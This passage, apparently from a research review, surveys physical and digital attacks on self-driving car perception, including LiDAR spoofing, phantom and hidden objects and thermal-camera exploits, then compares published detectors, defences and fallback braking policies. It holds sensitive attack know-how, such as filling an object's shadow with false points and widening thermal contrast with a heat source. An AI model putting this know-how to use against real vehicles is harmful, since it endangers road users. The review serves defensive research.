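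It is doubtful that the image contributed to that result. The paper describes an early-fusion system that attaches image features to each laser point before detection, much like PointPainting. But the only detector it names is a pre-trained PointPillars, which in its standard version uses only LiDAR points. For PointPillars to use image features as well, it would need a network to produce them and training on the combined data. Khan and Hasan describe neither. They also attribute one example phantom, a pedestrian, to the injected points without mentioning the image.

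The researchers could have settled the matter by repeating the 400 trials twice, once with the false points but unaltered images, and once with the altered images but no false points. If the detector doesn't use the image, the false points alone would again produce 342 false objects. The reported rate is no higher than expected from LiDAR spoofing alone, given how readily LiDAR-only detectors detected Sato and colleagues' false car when the LiDAR's timing was predictable. Until someone runs these controls, the 85.5% is best read as a result about false LiDAR points rather than about fusion.

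Khan and Hasan also edited the sensor data directly, pasting pictures of real objects into the images and inserting clusters of points into the LiDAR files. They did not use a projector or spoofing device. They acknowledge this limit and leave the physical attack for future work.

Producing the same data on a road would be much harder. Khan and colleagues, whose survey describes a version of this attack, note that car cameras have filters that block most infrared light. An infrared beam, which people can't see, therefore has to be very strong for the camera to detect it, but a beam that is too strong saturates the camera and can spoil the pattern. Sunlight and distance weaken the pattern further. The attacker also has to align the two false signals to within about 10 to 50 milliseconds, and a car at 60 km/h moves 0.8 metres in 50 milliseconds. Newer LiDARs randomise their timing, which would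 make the attack harder still. No one yet knows whether an attacker can make both sensors detect the same false object in front of a moving car.

### More sensors and different viewpoints

To defend against attacks that fool both the camera and the LiDAR, Cao and colleagues suggest adding radar, as well as more cameras and LiDARs that observe the same area from different positions. A shape that hides a cone from one angle may not hide it from another. They did not test these defences, and they warn that an object's shape can affect radar too.

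Zhu and colleagues tested whether adding radar helps. Using KITTI scenes with simulated radar, they compared their boards with an earlier attack that hides a car from a camera and a LiDAR by placing a printed object on its roof. The earlier attack had no effect on radar, so the system with all three sensors detected the car every time. The boards, which the team had designed to fool radar as well, hid the car in 94% of cases. On the real car, too, the radar missed the target in every frame under attack, so removing the radar would not have changed the combined result.

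In learned fusion, an added sensor helps only if the network makes good use of it. Zhu and colleagues adapted their attack to six learned systems, which had all detected every target car before the attack. They then estimated how much each system relied on each sensor by changing one property of the boards at a time: position for LiDAR, colour for the camera and angle for radar.

| System | Cars detected under attack | Reliance on LiDAR | Reliance on camera | Reliance on radar |
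|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFusion | 8% | 0.81 | 0.19 | No radar |
| Radarnet | 2% | 0.90 | No camera | 0.10 |
| CRFNet | 4% | No LiDAR | 0.77 | 0.23 |
| LFusion | 0% | No LiDAR | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| RRPN | 0% | No LiDAR | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| HD-FPNet | 10% | 0.19 | 0.72 | 0.09 |

HD-FPNet uses all three sensors, but its result depends mostly on the camera. RRPN uses radar to choose which parts of the image to examine, so if the radar misses an object, the system never properly examines that part of the image. Weighted Box Fusion, a late-fusion method, relied on the three sensors almost equally (0.37 for LiDAR, 0.35 for the camera and 0.28 for radar). These estimates are rough, because moving a board affects all three sensors, not just the LiDAR. Even so, they suggest that the number of sensors is a poor guide to how well a system would resist an attack.

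Extra viewpoints on a car are less useful at long range because the cameras see a distant object from nearly the same direction. Two cameras 1.5 metres apart on a car's roof view an object 7 metres straight ahead from directions that differ by about 12 degrees, but at 35 metres the difference is only 2.5 degrees. Cao and colleagues had already optimised their cone for rotations of up to 5 degrees either way. At long range, where the car has the most time to stop, the second camera's view would differ by less than the attack already allows for. Wider spacing helps, but the width of the car limits it. A roadside sensor could view the object from a very different direction, but the car would then depend on equipment outside it.

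*Agent-OBJ* (Li, Du and colleagues, November 2026) uses nuScenes data to generate pedestrian-shaped objects and optimise them to evade both a camera detector and a camera-LiDAR fusion detector from four angles. The attack is black-box, using only the boxes and confidence scores that the detectors output. The paper reports high success rates against both detectors. Because turning an object is equivalent to viewing it from another side, the results suggest that an attacker can plan for several viewpoints without knowing how the detectors work. The attacker still needs to run the detectors many times, with eight queries for every candidate object.

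As a car moves, its laser pulses hit different parts of an object, so earlier LiDAR scans can contain evidence of the object even when the current scan does not. Using past scans can therefore help against an attack optimised for a single moment, which may fail. In *AdvMTO*, Cui, Tan and colleagues (2026) attacked a version of BEVFusion that combines the current scan with nine earlier ones, and they included those earlier scans in their optimisation. They report that, with white-box access, the attack effectively suppressed traffic-cone detection in BEVFusion, in a second fusion detector called DeepInteraction, and in the camera-only BEVFormer.

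Both attacks are digital, and neither paper tests a car with extra cameras or LiDARs at new positions. They do test the assumption behind that proposal, that no object can fool the sensors from many views at once. The results suggest that more views make the attacker's search for such an object harder, but a designer shouldn't count on the search failing.

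## Which detectors catch false or hidden objects while the car drives?

Engineers can also leave the perception software as it is and run a separate detector beside it that looks for signs of an attack. Most of these detectors test whether each object the software reports could be real. Some check whether laser pulses behaved as they would around a solid object, others check whether the object has a plausible history, and others compare it with another sensor's data. Nearly all published tests add the attack to data from recorded or simulated driving.

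### Pulses that pass through a solid object

*Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2020) explains why an earlier attack could make Apollo's detector report a car just ahead from only 60 LiDAR points, when a real one should return about 2,000. Many real cars in the training data return few points because another vehicle blocks the view, so the detector learns that a sparse cluster can be a car but doesn't learn to check whether anything is in the way. The researchers copied the point patterns of partly hidden cars into empty space 5 to 8 metres ahead and fooled three detectors more than 80% of the time, without using knowledge of their internals.

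Their detector, CARLO, looks for the missing obstruction. A pulse that returns from a wall 30 metres away must have crossed empty air to get there. If perception reports a car 7 metres ahead, but most pulses aimed at it return from farther away, the car can't be solid. CARLO's quick test calculates

g = points behind the reported box / all points in the directions the box covers

Suppose 2,000 pulses travel in those directions and all return. A real car might stop 1,900 of them, so g is 100/2,000, or 5%. If an attacker fakes the car with 60 points, the other 1,940 pulses land behind it, so g is 97%.

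The quick test takes about 5 milliseconds per object, but inaccurate boxes and stray ground points make real and fake objects harder to tell apart. CARLO therefore uses it only for clear cases. For the rest, it divides the box into cubes 25 centimetres wide and calculates what share of them the pulses crossed. This takes about 100 milliseconds, but it completely separated real and fake cars in the data the team used to develop it. Together, the two tests average 8.5 milliseconds per car.

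On KITTI recordings, CARLO cut the attack's average success rate to 5.5%. At least 99.5% of the objects it flagged were fake. The team had added a fake car to every scene, so CARLO wrongly flagged roughly one real vehicle per 200 scenes, always at least 40 metres away. The team also tried an adaptive attack meant to shrink the reported box, leaving less room inside it for pulses to cross. It failed because it could only move or scale the false points as a group, which hardly changed the box.

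SVF, the team's second defence, builds the same idea into the detector. A neural network first examines the point cloud from the LiDAR's viewpoint, where the gaps in a sparse fake car are obvious, and scores how likely each point is to belong to a vehicle. An ordinary 3D detector then uses those scores. SVF reduced the attack's average success rate to 2.3%. In an adaptive attack, the false points' average score stayed below 0.2, compared with about 0.73 for real vehicles. However, SVF requires retraining, and it lowered PointPillars' average precision on moderately difficult cars from 76.9% to 74.1%.

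Both defences assume that an attacker can add at most 200 points. Sun and colleagues concede that if an attacker could add about 1,500, no software of this kind could tell a fake car from a real one, and emergency braking would then be safer. Three years later, Sato and colleagues injected more than 6,000 points into the same model of LiDAR. The assumption is more reasonable for newer sensors, whose random timing prevents an attacker from arranging points into a dense, accurate shape.

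### The empty region behind an object

CARLO works less well for pedestrians and cyclists, who are small and return few LiDAR points even when they are real. *Shadow-Catcher* (Hau, Demetriou and colleagues, 2020) examines the space behind an object instead. A solid object blocks the LiDAR's pulses and leaves an empty region, or shadow, behind it. In 120 KITTI scenes, 597 of 607 objects had shadows.

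The software draws lines from the LiDAR past the corners of the reported box to find the sides of the shadow. Similar triangles give its length:

length = d·h/(H − h)

Here d is the distance to the far side of the object, h is the object's height and H is the LiDAR's height. With a LiDAR 2 metres above the road, a car 1.5 metres tall whose far side is 10 metres away casts a shadow 10 × 1.5/0.5 = 30 metres long. The software scores any points inside the shadow, giving less weight to likely measurement errors. If the shadow looks abnormal, a classifier decides whether the object is fake or whether it is real and someone has put false points behind it.

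That last step matters because a detector that discards objects gives attackers a new way to hide real ones. An attacker could fill a real pedestrian's shadow with false points so that the car rejects the pedestrian as a phantom. Hau and colleagues designed such an attack using full knowledge of their detector, Shadow-Catcher, and report that the detector withstood it. Overall, Shadow-Catcher recognised abnormal shadows with more than 94% accuracy for vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists.

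The method is reliable only within about 10 metres. These LiDARs keep only the strongest return from each pulse, so every false point replaces a real one, and an attacker who adds enough points also creates a convincing shadow. In KITTI, a patch of empty ground 2 metres square returns an average of 859 points at 5 to 10 metres, but only 196 at 15 to 20 metres. An attacker with 200 points could replace all the real points in the farther patch. A phantom 20 metres ahead could therefore pass the test and still make the car brake.

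Checks on the geometry of a single scan should also miss false objects whose geometry is correct. The frustum attack places false points behind a real car, in space the car already hides, so few pulses cross the false object. This probably helps explain how Hallyburton and colleagues got the attack past CARLO, SVF and Shadow-Catcher. A mirror should be at least as hard to detect, because the scene it reflects has its own ordinary obstructions and shadows.

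### Objects without a past

*Temporal Consistency Checks to Detect LiDAR Spoofing Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (You, Hau and Demetriou, 2021) presents 3D-TC2, software that checks current detections against earlier scans. This works because a real car 8 metres ahead was somewhere nearby a tenth of a second ago. 3D-TC2 uses the previous 20 LiDAR scans to predict what should now occupy each cell of an overhead map. It then places the object detector's current boxes on that map and finds the most common class in the cells under each box. A phantom that has just appeared has no history, so its box covers mostly "background" cells and the software flags it.

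The team placed one false object about 8 metres ahead in each of 362 nuScenes scans and detected more than 98% of the false cars. Pedestrians were harder because, even without an attack, only a little over half of the cells in a real pedestrian's box matched, and the rule requires a majority.

*ADoPT* (Cho, Cao and colleagues, 2023) works on the raw points instead of boxes. It estimates how each point moved between scans, penalising estimates in which neighbouring points move apart. It then shifts the points from the last ten scans, or one second of data, to where they should be now and overlays the new scan. Finally, it groups nearby points into clusters and discards every cluster that contains an old point, leaving only those that have appeared suddenly.

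Cho and colleagues compared the three detectors on nuScenes, using up to 200 false points in dense attacks and up to 64 in sparse ones. A false alarm is a normal scan that the detector flagged.

| Result | CARLO | 3D-TC2 with PointPillars | 3D-TC2 with SECOND | ADoPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms, dense test | 47.2% | 20.7% | 19.6% | 4.5% |
| Dense cars caught | 48.0% | 98.6% | 98.3% | 97.2% |
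| Dense cyclists caught | 49.4% | 95.0% | 45.8% | 98.3% |
| Dense pedestrians caught | 48.0% | 56.9% | 47.5% | 95.2% |
| False alarms, sparse test | 47.9% | 16.6% | 16.3% | 9.3% |
| Sparse cars caught | 54.4% | 53.5% | 84.2% | 85.4% |

CARLO did little better than chance, flagging normal scans almost as often as attacked ones. Some of the difference from its original results comes from counting scans instead of objects. If a scan contains 22 objects, wrongly flagging 3% of objects would flag nearly half of all scans. The LiDAR used for nuScenes also has 32 beams, half as many as KITTI's, so real cars return fewer points. But neither difference fully explains why CARLO caught only half of the false cars. Cho and colleagues blame the detectors' boxes, which CARLO uses in its calculations and which often fit objects loosely.

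ADoPT's results somewhat overstate how well it would work on the road, because it was tuned separately for dense and sparse attacks, and the type of attack would not be known in advance. Even the lower false-alarm rate of 4.5% means a false alarm about every two seconds at ten scans per second, which is thousands of times the rate that already looked too high in the earlier calculation. ADoPT is also slow, taking 2.1 seconds, during which a car at 60 km/h travels 35 metres. A faster version takes 0.7 seconds and keeps about 87% of the detection accuracy.

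A more serious problem is that the tests of 3D-TC2 and ADoPT covered only phantoms that lasted a single scan, which a tracker that waits for three detections in five frames would already ignore. A phantom that lasts longer soon builds up a history, and one that starts far away and drives closer would look even more natural. Cho and colleagues suggest deleting false points from each scan so that they never enter the history, but they did not test this. Deleting points would also require the first detection to be correct. A child who steps out from behind a parked van has no history either, and a car that deleted the child's points could hit the child.

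An object's movement can also reveal a wrong label. PercepGuard, described in *That Person Moves Like A Car*, checks whether an object's track fits its class, so a "pedestrian" moving at 50 km/h would raise an alarm. Against adaptive attacks, it caught 99% of misclassified objects with a false-alarm rate of 5%. It would probably miss a phantom pedestrian moving at walking pace, because its track would fit its class.

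### Checking reported objects against the camera

The best-documented detector that compares reported objects with camera images is PhyScout (Xu, Deng and colleagues, 2024). It finds keypoints, which are small, distinctive image details such as corners and edges. It tracks them from frame to frame and works out their 3D positions from the car's own movement. It then predicts where each keypoint should appear in the current image and calculates an error score from the differences between the predicted and actual positions.

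PhyScout tests a reported object by assigning its reported distance to the keypoints inside its box. Suppose spoofing creates a phantom 10 metres ahead, but the image inside the box shows a kerb 40 metres away. One keypoint is 100 pixels from the centre of the image, and the camera has a focal length of 1,000 pixels. If the car moves forward one metre, a point 10 metres away would shift outwards to about 111 pixels, but a point on the kerb would shift only to about 103. The keypoints move as the kerb does, so the error score rises above a set threshold and PhyScout raises an alarm.

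PhyScout also detects hidden objects. When an object disappears from the perception system's list, the software predicts where its box should now be. If the keypoints there still move as expected, the object is probably still present, and PhyScout raises an alarm. It also raises an alarm when an object's class suddenly changes, for example from "car" to "bird", but its keypoints keep moving as before.

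Xu and colleagues ran PhyScout alongside Apollo in the CARLA simulator. PhyScout detected false, hidden and misclassified objects in 55 to 58 milliseconds, using only an ordinary processor. Apollo took 208 milliseconds to turn a false object into a control command, so a warning could arrive before the car reacted.

The PhyScout team simulated the attacks by changing messages inside Apollo, which left the camera images intact. This tests the detector's logic fairly but gives little evidence of how it would handle an attack that also disturbs the image. The only physical trial used a small robot that drove towards printed stop signs indoors at 1 metre per second. PhyScout detected every sign altered to hide it from perception and raised no alarms for normal signs, but the trial was too small to establish a false-alarm rate for road driving.

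The adaptive tests also did not cover hiding a single car or making a phantom look real. Both tests measured the error across the whole frame. In one, the researchers had to move more than 62% of the keypoints in a frame to cause a false alarm. In the other, they optimised patches up to 96 pixels wide to raise the error score, which stayed well below the threshold. To hide a single car, an attacker needs to disturb only the keypoints in that car's box, and a patch on the car might cover enough of them. To make a phantom look real, the attacker would need to lower the error instead.

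### Comparing raw sensor data

Other detectors compare sensor data before the perception system turns it into objects. *Detecting and Identifying Optical Signal Attacks on Autonomous Driving Systems* (2021) compares LiDAR distances with those from a stereo camera. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels and cameras 20 centimetres apart, a real object 10 metres away should shift by 20 pixels between the two images. If LiDAR detects a phantom at that distance but the cameras show a wall 40 metres away, the shift is only 5 pixels. *Sensor Data Validation and Driving Safety in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2022) takes the same approach and also identifies which sensor an attacker has compromised.

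This comparison does not need a reported object, so it should also detect an obstacle that the stereo camera measures but the LiDAR misses. However, it depends on correct stereo distances, which the repeating patterns in *Illusion of Depth* can falsify.

*What Would Trojans Do?* (2023) combines object tracks from the LiDAR with tracks from a single camera and adds a monitor for imbalances between the two sensors' data. This significantly reduced the attack success rate. Attacks on the camera alone had little effect on safety because the fusion system relied so heavily on LiDAR for 3D positions. A monitor for such a system therefore needs to be especially good at detecting LiDAR attacks.

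*Detecting Temporal Misalignment Attacks in Multimodal Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (Shahriar et al., 2026) presents AION, a detector that tests whether the camera and LiDAR data come from the same moment. AION uses trained networks to convert images and LiDAR scans into comparable features. It then uses dynamic time warping to find the best match between the two sequences, allowing one to run ahead of the other. If an attacker delays the camera by three frames, each image matches an older LiDAR scan better than the current one.

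AION is a detector for delays introduced through the car's network. On the KITTI and nuScenes datasets, it had an AUROC of about 0.95 when one sensor was under attack and 0.92 for most attacks on both sensors. AUROC is the chance that the detector rates a random attacked sample as more suspicious than a random normal one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. AION would probably miss a roadside phantom, because the false points arrive on time.

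Two other recent detectors use only cameras. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) compares the boxes from an object detector with the outlines from a segmentation network, since an altered image may cause an error in one but not the other. *AD²* (2026) trains a classifier to detect inconsistencies between overlapping camera views and between successive frames. Neither detector can identify false LiDAR points. Both might also miss a convincing picture of a person, because the two networks would both detect a person and the camera views would be consistent.

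Camera-LiDAR checks also can't catch an attack that fools both sensors in the same way, such as the altered cone described earlier or the matching phantom that Khan and Hasan proposed. Yahia and colleagues warn that at night a simple check could discard a real obstacle because the LiDAR detects it and the camera does not.

The table gives results for the six detectors with the fullest published tests. All figures come from the detectors' developers, except 3D-TC2's false-alarm figures, which come from Cho and colleagues.

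| Detector | Data and attacks | Detection result | False alarms | Delay | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARLO | KITTI; false cars | About 95% caught | At most 0.5% of flagged objects were real | 8.5 ms per car | Yes; failed |
| SVF | KITTI; false cars | 2.3% average attack success | Not measured as alarms; slightly lower accuracy | No separate check | Yes; failed |
| Shadow-Catcher | KITTI; false vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists | Over 94% accuracy | Included in accuracy | 3 to 21 ms per object | Yes, to make the car reject real objects; failed |
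| 3D-TC2 | nuScenes; single-scan phantoms | Over 98% of false cars | 16 to 21% of normal scans | About 24 ms per scan | No |
| ADoPT | nuScenes; single-scan phantoms | 85 to 98%, depending on attack | 4.5 to 9.3% of normal scans | 0.7 to 2.1 s | No |
| PhyScout | CARLA; false, hidden and misclassified objects | All test cases | None in a small indoor trial | 55 to 58 ms | Yes, across whole frames; failed |

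### Objects that perception never reports

CARLO and Shadow-Catcher test the boxes that perception reports, so they cannot catch a hidden object, which has no box. ADoPT does not need boxes, but it looks only for clusters that have appeared and leaves removal attacks to future work.

*Object Removal Attacks on LiDAR-based 3D Object Detectors* (2021) describes a black-box attack that moves an object's points outside its bounding box, so that the detector no longer reports the object. *You Can't See Me* (2022) describes an attack that makes the LiDAR software's filters discard the points. On a VLP-16 LiDAR, it covered a horizontal angle of 45 degrees, enough to span several objects. The paper reports that existing defences are ineffective against this attack and outlines two others. Fake Shadow Detection looks for an empty region with no object in front of it, and Azimuth-based Detection looks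 for directions with missing measurements.

Both proposals search the raw scan for gaps, so they don't depend on perception to report an object first. They should work better against attacks that delete points than against attacks that move them. For example, a mirror that reflects pulses onto the road leaves no gap. Open sky also returns no pulses, so the software would have to identify where a gap is abnormal.

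PhyScout can detect a hidden object only if perception reported it at least once. In Sato and colleagues' road test, the laser tracked the car from as far as 110 metres away. If an attack starts that early, the car may never detect a pedestrian, and PhyScout would have no earlier box to carry forward.

*Spoofing Detection for LiDAR in Autonomous Vehicles* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proposes examining the LiDAR signal before it is converted into points. In principle, this could detect both phantom objects and objects hidden by laser, since both attacks require an attacker's light to reach the sensor. It would not help against a mirror, which reflects the sensor's own pulses.

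### Thermal cameras as an extra check

A thermal camera measures heat that objects emit, so it can detect a pedestrian in darkness or fog. It could also expose a LiDAR phantom that gives off no heat, as Yahia and colleagues found in their mirror tests. Companies including Zoox and Nuro have added thermal cameras to their vehicles. But *The Heat is On* (Bhupathiraju, Xie and colleagues, NDSS 2026) reports three weaknesses that an attacker can exploit with an ordinary heat source whose radiation people can't see.

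The first is in equalisation, the step that adjusts contrast. A thermal sensor records thousands of intensity levels, which the software usually compresses to 256. Normally it limits how many of those 256 levels the most common temperatures take up, leaving more contrast for everything else. In a scene with widely varied temperatures, this limit has no effect and the compression becomes linear. An extra heat source can then widen the temperature range until a pedestrian barely stands out. For example, if 256 levels cover 40 degrees, a pedestrian 10 degrees warmer than the background differs from it by 64 levels. If they cover 200 degrees, the difference is only 13.

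The second weakness is in calibration. Thermal sensors drift, so the software corrects each pixel every few minutes. If a heat source stays in view during a correction, for example while the car waits at a traffic light, it can leave a false shape in the images, even minutes after the source has gone. The third weakness is in the optics. Reflections inside the camera can produce a ghost image in the shape of the heat source, which a detector may classify as a person.

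The researchers tested three thermal cameras, three detectors, and two models that combine thermal and ordinary images. The equalisation attack lowered mean average precision by up to 50% for pedestrian detection and by 45% for the fusion models. In driving tests at up to 40 km/h, the system missed pedestrians in up to 100% of cases, and attempts to create false obstacles succeeded up to 91% of the time.

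The team's repairs detect when one of these weaknesses is affecting the image and adjust the processing. In the team's own tests, the repairs reduced the precision lost to equalisation from 50% to 4% and removed all the false shapes in outdoor tests.

Adding a thermal camera still makes a coordinated attack harder. To support a LiDAR phantom, an attacker would need to create a false heat shape in the same place at the same time. A check over several frames might expose a false shape left by calibration, because it stays at the same pixels as the car moves, while a real object shifts and grows as the car approaches. Hiding a pedestrian at night is a greater concern. The ordinary camera works worst then, and an attacker with a laser and a heat source could target both the LiDAR and the thermal camera, which would normally compensate.

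## What should the car do when its sensors disagree?

When a detector raises an alarm, the car may have only a second or two to act. Suppose the LiDAR shows a stopped vehicle ahead and the camera shows an empty lane. Braking hard could cause a rear-end collision if the vehicle is a phantom, but driving on will cause a collision if it is real. The car can't tell from the conflict alone which sensor is wrong, so engineers need responses that do tolerable harm in either case.

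### The cost of waiting

A car that travels at speed v and brakes at a constant rate a stops in

distance = v·t + v²/(2a)

where t is the time before the brakes act. At 50 km/h, v is 13.9 metres per second. A realistic figure for firm braking is 6 m/s². *Check Your Blind Spots* (2026), a paper on driving perception, uses that rate plus an allowance of 0.4 seconds to decide which simulated collisions the car could have prevented.

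With no delay, the car stops in 13.9²/12 ≈ 16 metres. Confirming the obstacle over three frames takes about 0.3 seconds and adds 4 metres.

| Speed | Brakes at once | Waits 0.3 s | Waits 1 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 5.8 m | 8.3 m | 14.1 m |
| 50 km/h | 16.1 m | 20.2 m | 30.0 m |
| 100 km/h | 64.3 m | 72.6 m | 92.1 m |

Waiting 0.3 seconds to brake adds about four metres to the stopping distance of a car at 50 km/h. If a real obstacle is 16 metres away, the car just stops in time if it brakes at once, but hits the obstacle at about 25 km/h if it waits.

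But the car can brake gently while it waits. Braking at 2 m/s² during those 0.3 seconds recovers 1.4 of the 4 metres. If the obstacle turns out to be false, the car has slowed by only about 2 km/h.

### Responses from mildest to most severe

The mildest response is to keep driving and gather more frames, which works against attacks that are hard to sustain. *How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles*, a survey of 121 papers by Zhang, Luo and colleagues, points out that an attacker who wants to hide an object has to keep it hidden, because trackers tolerate an occasional missed detection. It cites one study in which misleading a car's motion predictions was much harder for six frames than for one. But extra frames do little against a mirror or a well-aimed laser, which can produce the same error for seconds.

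Yahia and colleagues suggest that the car slow down until later readings resolve the conflict, though they did not test this. Slowing down gives the car more time to check an obstacle before it has to brake. At 30 km/h, it could spend 1.2 seconds checking an obstacle 16 metres away and still stop in time.

Gentle braking is also safer for the traffic behind. Suppose both cars are doing 50 km/h, and the driver behind takes one second to react and can brake at 6 m/s². If the front car also brakes at 6 m/s², the driver behind needs a gap of 14 metres to avoid a collision. If it brakes at 3 m/s², 3 metres is enough, but the front car then needs 32 metres to stop instead of 16.

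A car that can identify the faulty sensor can ignore it and drive using the others. To identify it, the car needs evidence from a third source, which could be another vehicle. *Cooperative Perception for Safe Control of Autonomous Vehicles under LiDAR Spoofing Attacks* (2023) describes cars that exchange LiDAR data about the area they can both observe. In the CARLA simulator, the system detected a spoofed obstacle because it appeared in only one car's data. The system recognised all three kinds of attack in the case study, and a safe controller then steered around the real obstacles. Each test was a single demonstration, so the results don't provide a collision rate. The method also needs a second suitably equipped car nearby.

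Discounting the wrong sensor could be disastrous. As a partial safeguard, the car can ignore a suspect sensor when it reports a clear road, but still slow down when it reports an obstacle. An attacker could then still delay the car with fake obstacles, but couldn't use that sensor to make the car treat a blocked road as clear.

An independent braking channel can act even if the main system has made the wrong choice. It typically brakes when the time to collision, which is the distance to an obstacle divided by the closing speed, falls below a set limit. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (Ganiuly, Bolatbek and Smaiyl, 2025) tested an emergency brake with a limit of 1.2 seconds. A car travelling at 50 km/h would start braking 16.7 metres from a stationary obstacle, which is barely enough distance to stop. At 100 km/h, it would start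 braking 33 metres away and still hit the obstacle at about 69 km/h.

Such a brake is a last resort, and it is independent only if it has its own sensor. The brake in this study used the same LiDAR detector as the cruise control, so an error in that detector affected both.

Remote staff are too slow to help with emergency braking, but they can tell a stopped or crawling car whether the road is clear. At Waymo, "fleet response" agents answer questions from the driving software, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025). Remote help depends on a working data connection and enough staff.

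Pulling over takes the car out of traffic, but the car has to find a suitable place and cross lanes or cycle paths using sensors that may be unreliable. *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (2025) presents FORTRESS, which uses an AI model to choose a safe destination based on the car's current surroundings. AESOP, an earlier system, plans a path to a fallback destination that engineers set in advance. FORTRESS is more flexible, but an attack on the camera might also cause it to choose the wrong destination.

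Stopping in the lane is the most drastic response, but it needs the least information about the surroundings, so it is a natural default when everything else fails. Smith argues in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that the definition of a minimal risk condition needs a minimum standard, because a car that simply pauses in an active lane may not have reached that condition.

Robots can use a different order. In *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026), a robot with no safe action left stops first. If that fails, it backs up a little, then looks for a new plan, and finally calls a human. This order is sensible if engineers have verified beforehand that braking is safe in every situation the robot will meet, which they can't do for a car with traffic behind it.

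### Fail-safe and fail-operational design

A fail-safe system responds to a fault by entering a state in which it should do no harm, as a lift does when it stops between floors. A fail-operational system keeps working after a fault, perhaps with reduced performance, long enough to finish the job or reach a safe place.

For a car, the difference is largely how long it must keep driving after the fault. An emergency stop from 100 km/h takes under 5 seconds. Reaching a motorway exit 2 kilometres away at 60 km/h takes two minutes, during which the remaining sensors and computers have to steer, brake and detect other vehicles. This requires a second channel that can drive the car by itself, which is expensive.

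A fail-operational car also needs a reliable way to choose between the channels. Under attack, both may appear healthy, and a car that picks the wrong one will keep driving on false data. A reasonable compromise is to keep moving slowly, brake for obstacles that either channel reports, and stop at the first safe place.

Moving on also takes the car past the attacker's device. The roadside laser that Sato and colleagues tested worked from up to 110 metres away, a distance a car covers in under 7 seconds at 60 km/h and about 20 seconds at 20 km/h. If the car stops in front of the laser, it stays within range. Driving past is safe only if the other sensors can detect whatever the laser is hiding, so the car would have to go very slowly.

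*Anywhere, Any-Stymie* (2026) shows both kinds of failure on a real military vehicle running its normal driving software. The attack used malware inside the LiDAR, which requires much deeper access than the physical attacks covered so far. When the researchers cut off the point cloud, the vehicle made an emergency stop that looked just like one caused by an ordinary fault. When they hid an obstacle instead, the vehicle drove into it. A fail-safe rule handles missing data well, but it can't respond to false data until something detects that they are false.

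### Why stopping is not always safe

The most immediate danger is a rear-end collision, as in the simulated mirror attacks by Yahia and colleagues. Ganiuly and colleagues measured the gap to another vehicle in seconds of travel time, though they did not simulate such crashes. In 38.7% of the runs with false braking, the gap fell below 1.2 seconds immediately afterwards.

An attacker may also want the car to stop. In *Too Afraid to Drive*, Wan, Shen and colleagues (2022) looked for ways to immobilise a car without deceiving its sensors. They placed harmless objects, such as cardboard boxes and parked bicycles, where a sensible driver would ignore them. They found nine flaws in three planning programs from Apollo and Autoware. Seven could make the car stop permanently, one could make it brake hard, and one could prevent it from reaching its destination in some other way.

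One flaw was that Apollo, when checking whether a lane is wide enough, adds a safety margin even around objects that are completely off the road, and can therefore classify a passable lane as too narrow. In simulation, cars stopped permanently on an empty road or in front of an empty junction. Comparing the sensors would not help here, because the camera and the LiDAR both detect the objects correctly.

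Zhang and colleagues suggest, but have not demonstrated, that an attacker could get the same result by spoofing objects at the roadside, or could hold a car at a junction indefinitely with a series of false objects. A single well-placed mirror might be enough to stop a whole fleet. If every robotaxi on a busy route stops at the same spot, the first one blocks those behind it.

Driverless cars have already blocked roads many times for reasons other than sensor-spoofing attacks. These incidents, listed below, show what happens when a car stops as a precaution.

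Wan and colleagues describe a video of a Waymo that got stuck for more than ten minutes because of traffic cones that were not blocking its path. The car contacted remote staff for help twice, which made things worse, and a roadside team eventually had to come. The car's display showed the cones correctly, so the researchers suspect the fault was in the planning software rather than the sensors.

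On 20 December 2025, a power cut put traffic lights out of action across San Francisco, and Waymos stopped in the middle of streets with their hazard lights flashing (Mijares Torres, 2025, *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage*). According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 junctions with failed lights that day, but sometimes sent requests to remote staff to confirm that it was safe to proceed. So many requests arrived at once that a backlog formed. Waymo then suspended the service and instructed its cars to pull over and park. The city's emergency management director later complained that public safety officers were having to move robotaxis themselves (Gioino, 2026, *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch*).

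On 31 March 2026, at least 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stopped on roads in Wuhan, and police blamed a "system failure", according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). Gioino reports that some passengers were trapped for up to two hours. There were minor collisions but no reported injuries, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). A commentary on a Chinese news site, 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), says the cars lost their connection to the cloud and stopped where they were as a "minimal risk" response. Baidu had not published the cause by September, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026).

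In July 2026, Waymos ran out of charge and blocked traffic in San Francisco (Popa, 2026, *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4*). In November, others got stuck on flooded streets there and caused traffic jams, and Waymo paused the service (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*).

An attacker who could make the sensors in many cars disagree at once might cause a similar backlog. Smith suspects that some companies also manage such surges badly, which makes delays grow faster than the staff shortage alone would explain. He notes that some of the stopped Waymos were blocking one another, so someone has to work out which car to move first.

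### Tests of fallback policies

Few published studies test what a car should do once an attack has corrupted its perception. Ganiuly and colleagues ran one of the fullest tests. They simulated six traffic situations 120 times each under normal conditions, then repeated them with errors that imitated the effects of known attacks. The car used only LiDAR, and the team introduced the errors by altering the detector's output rather than attacking the sensor itself.

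In motorway driving, the perception system sometimes lost the car ahead for more than 0.4 seconds, which led to collisions in 27.3% of runs. When the car reappeared, the controller treated it as a new vehicle and began braking 0.6 seconds late on average. At 100 km/h, a car travels 17 metres in that time. Phantom objects caused emergency braking in 41.8% of motorway runs.

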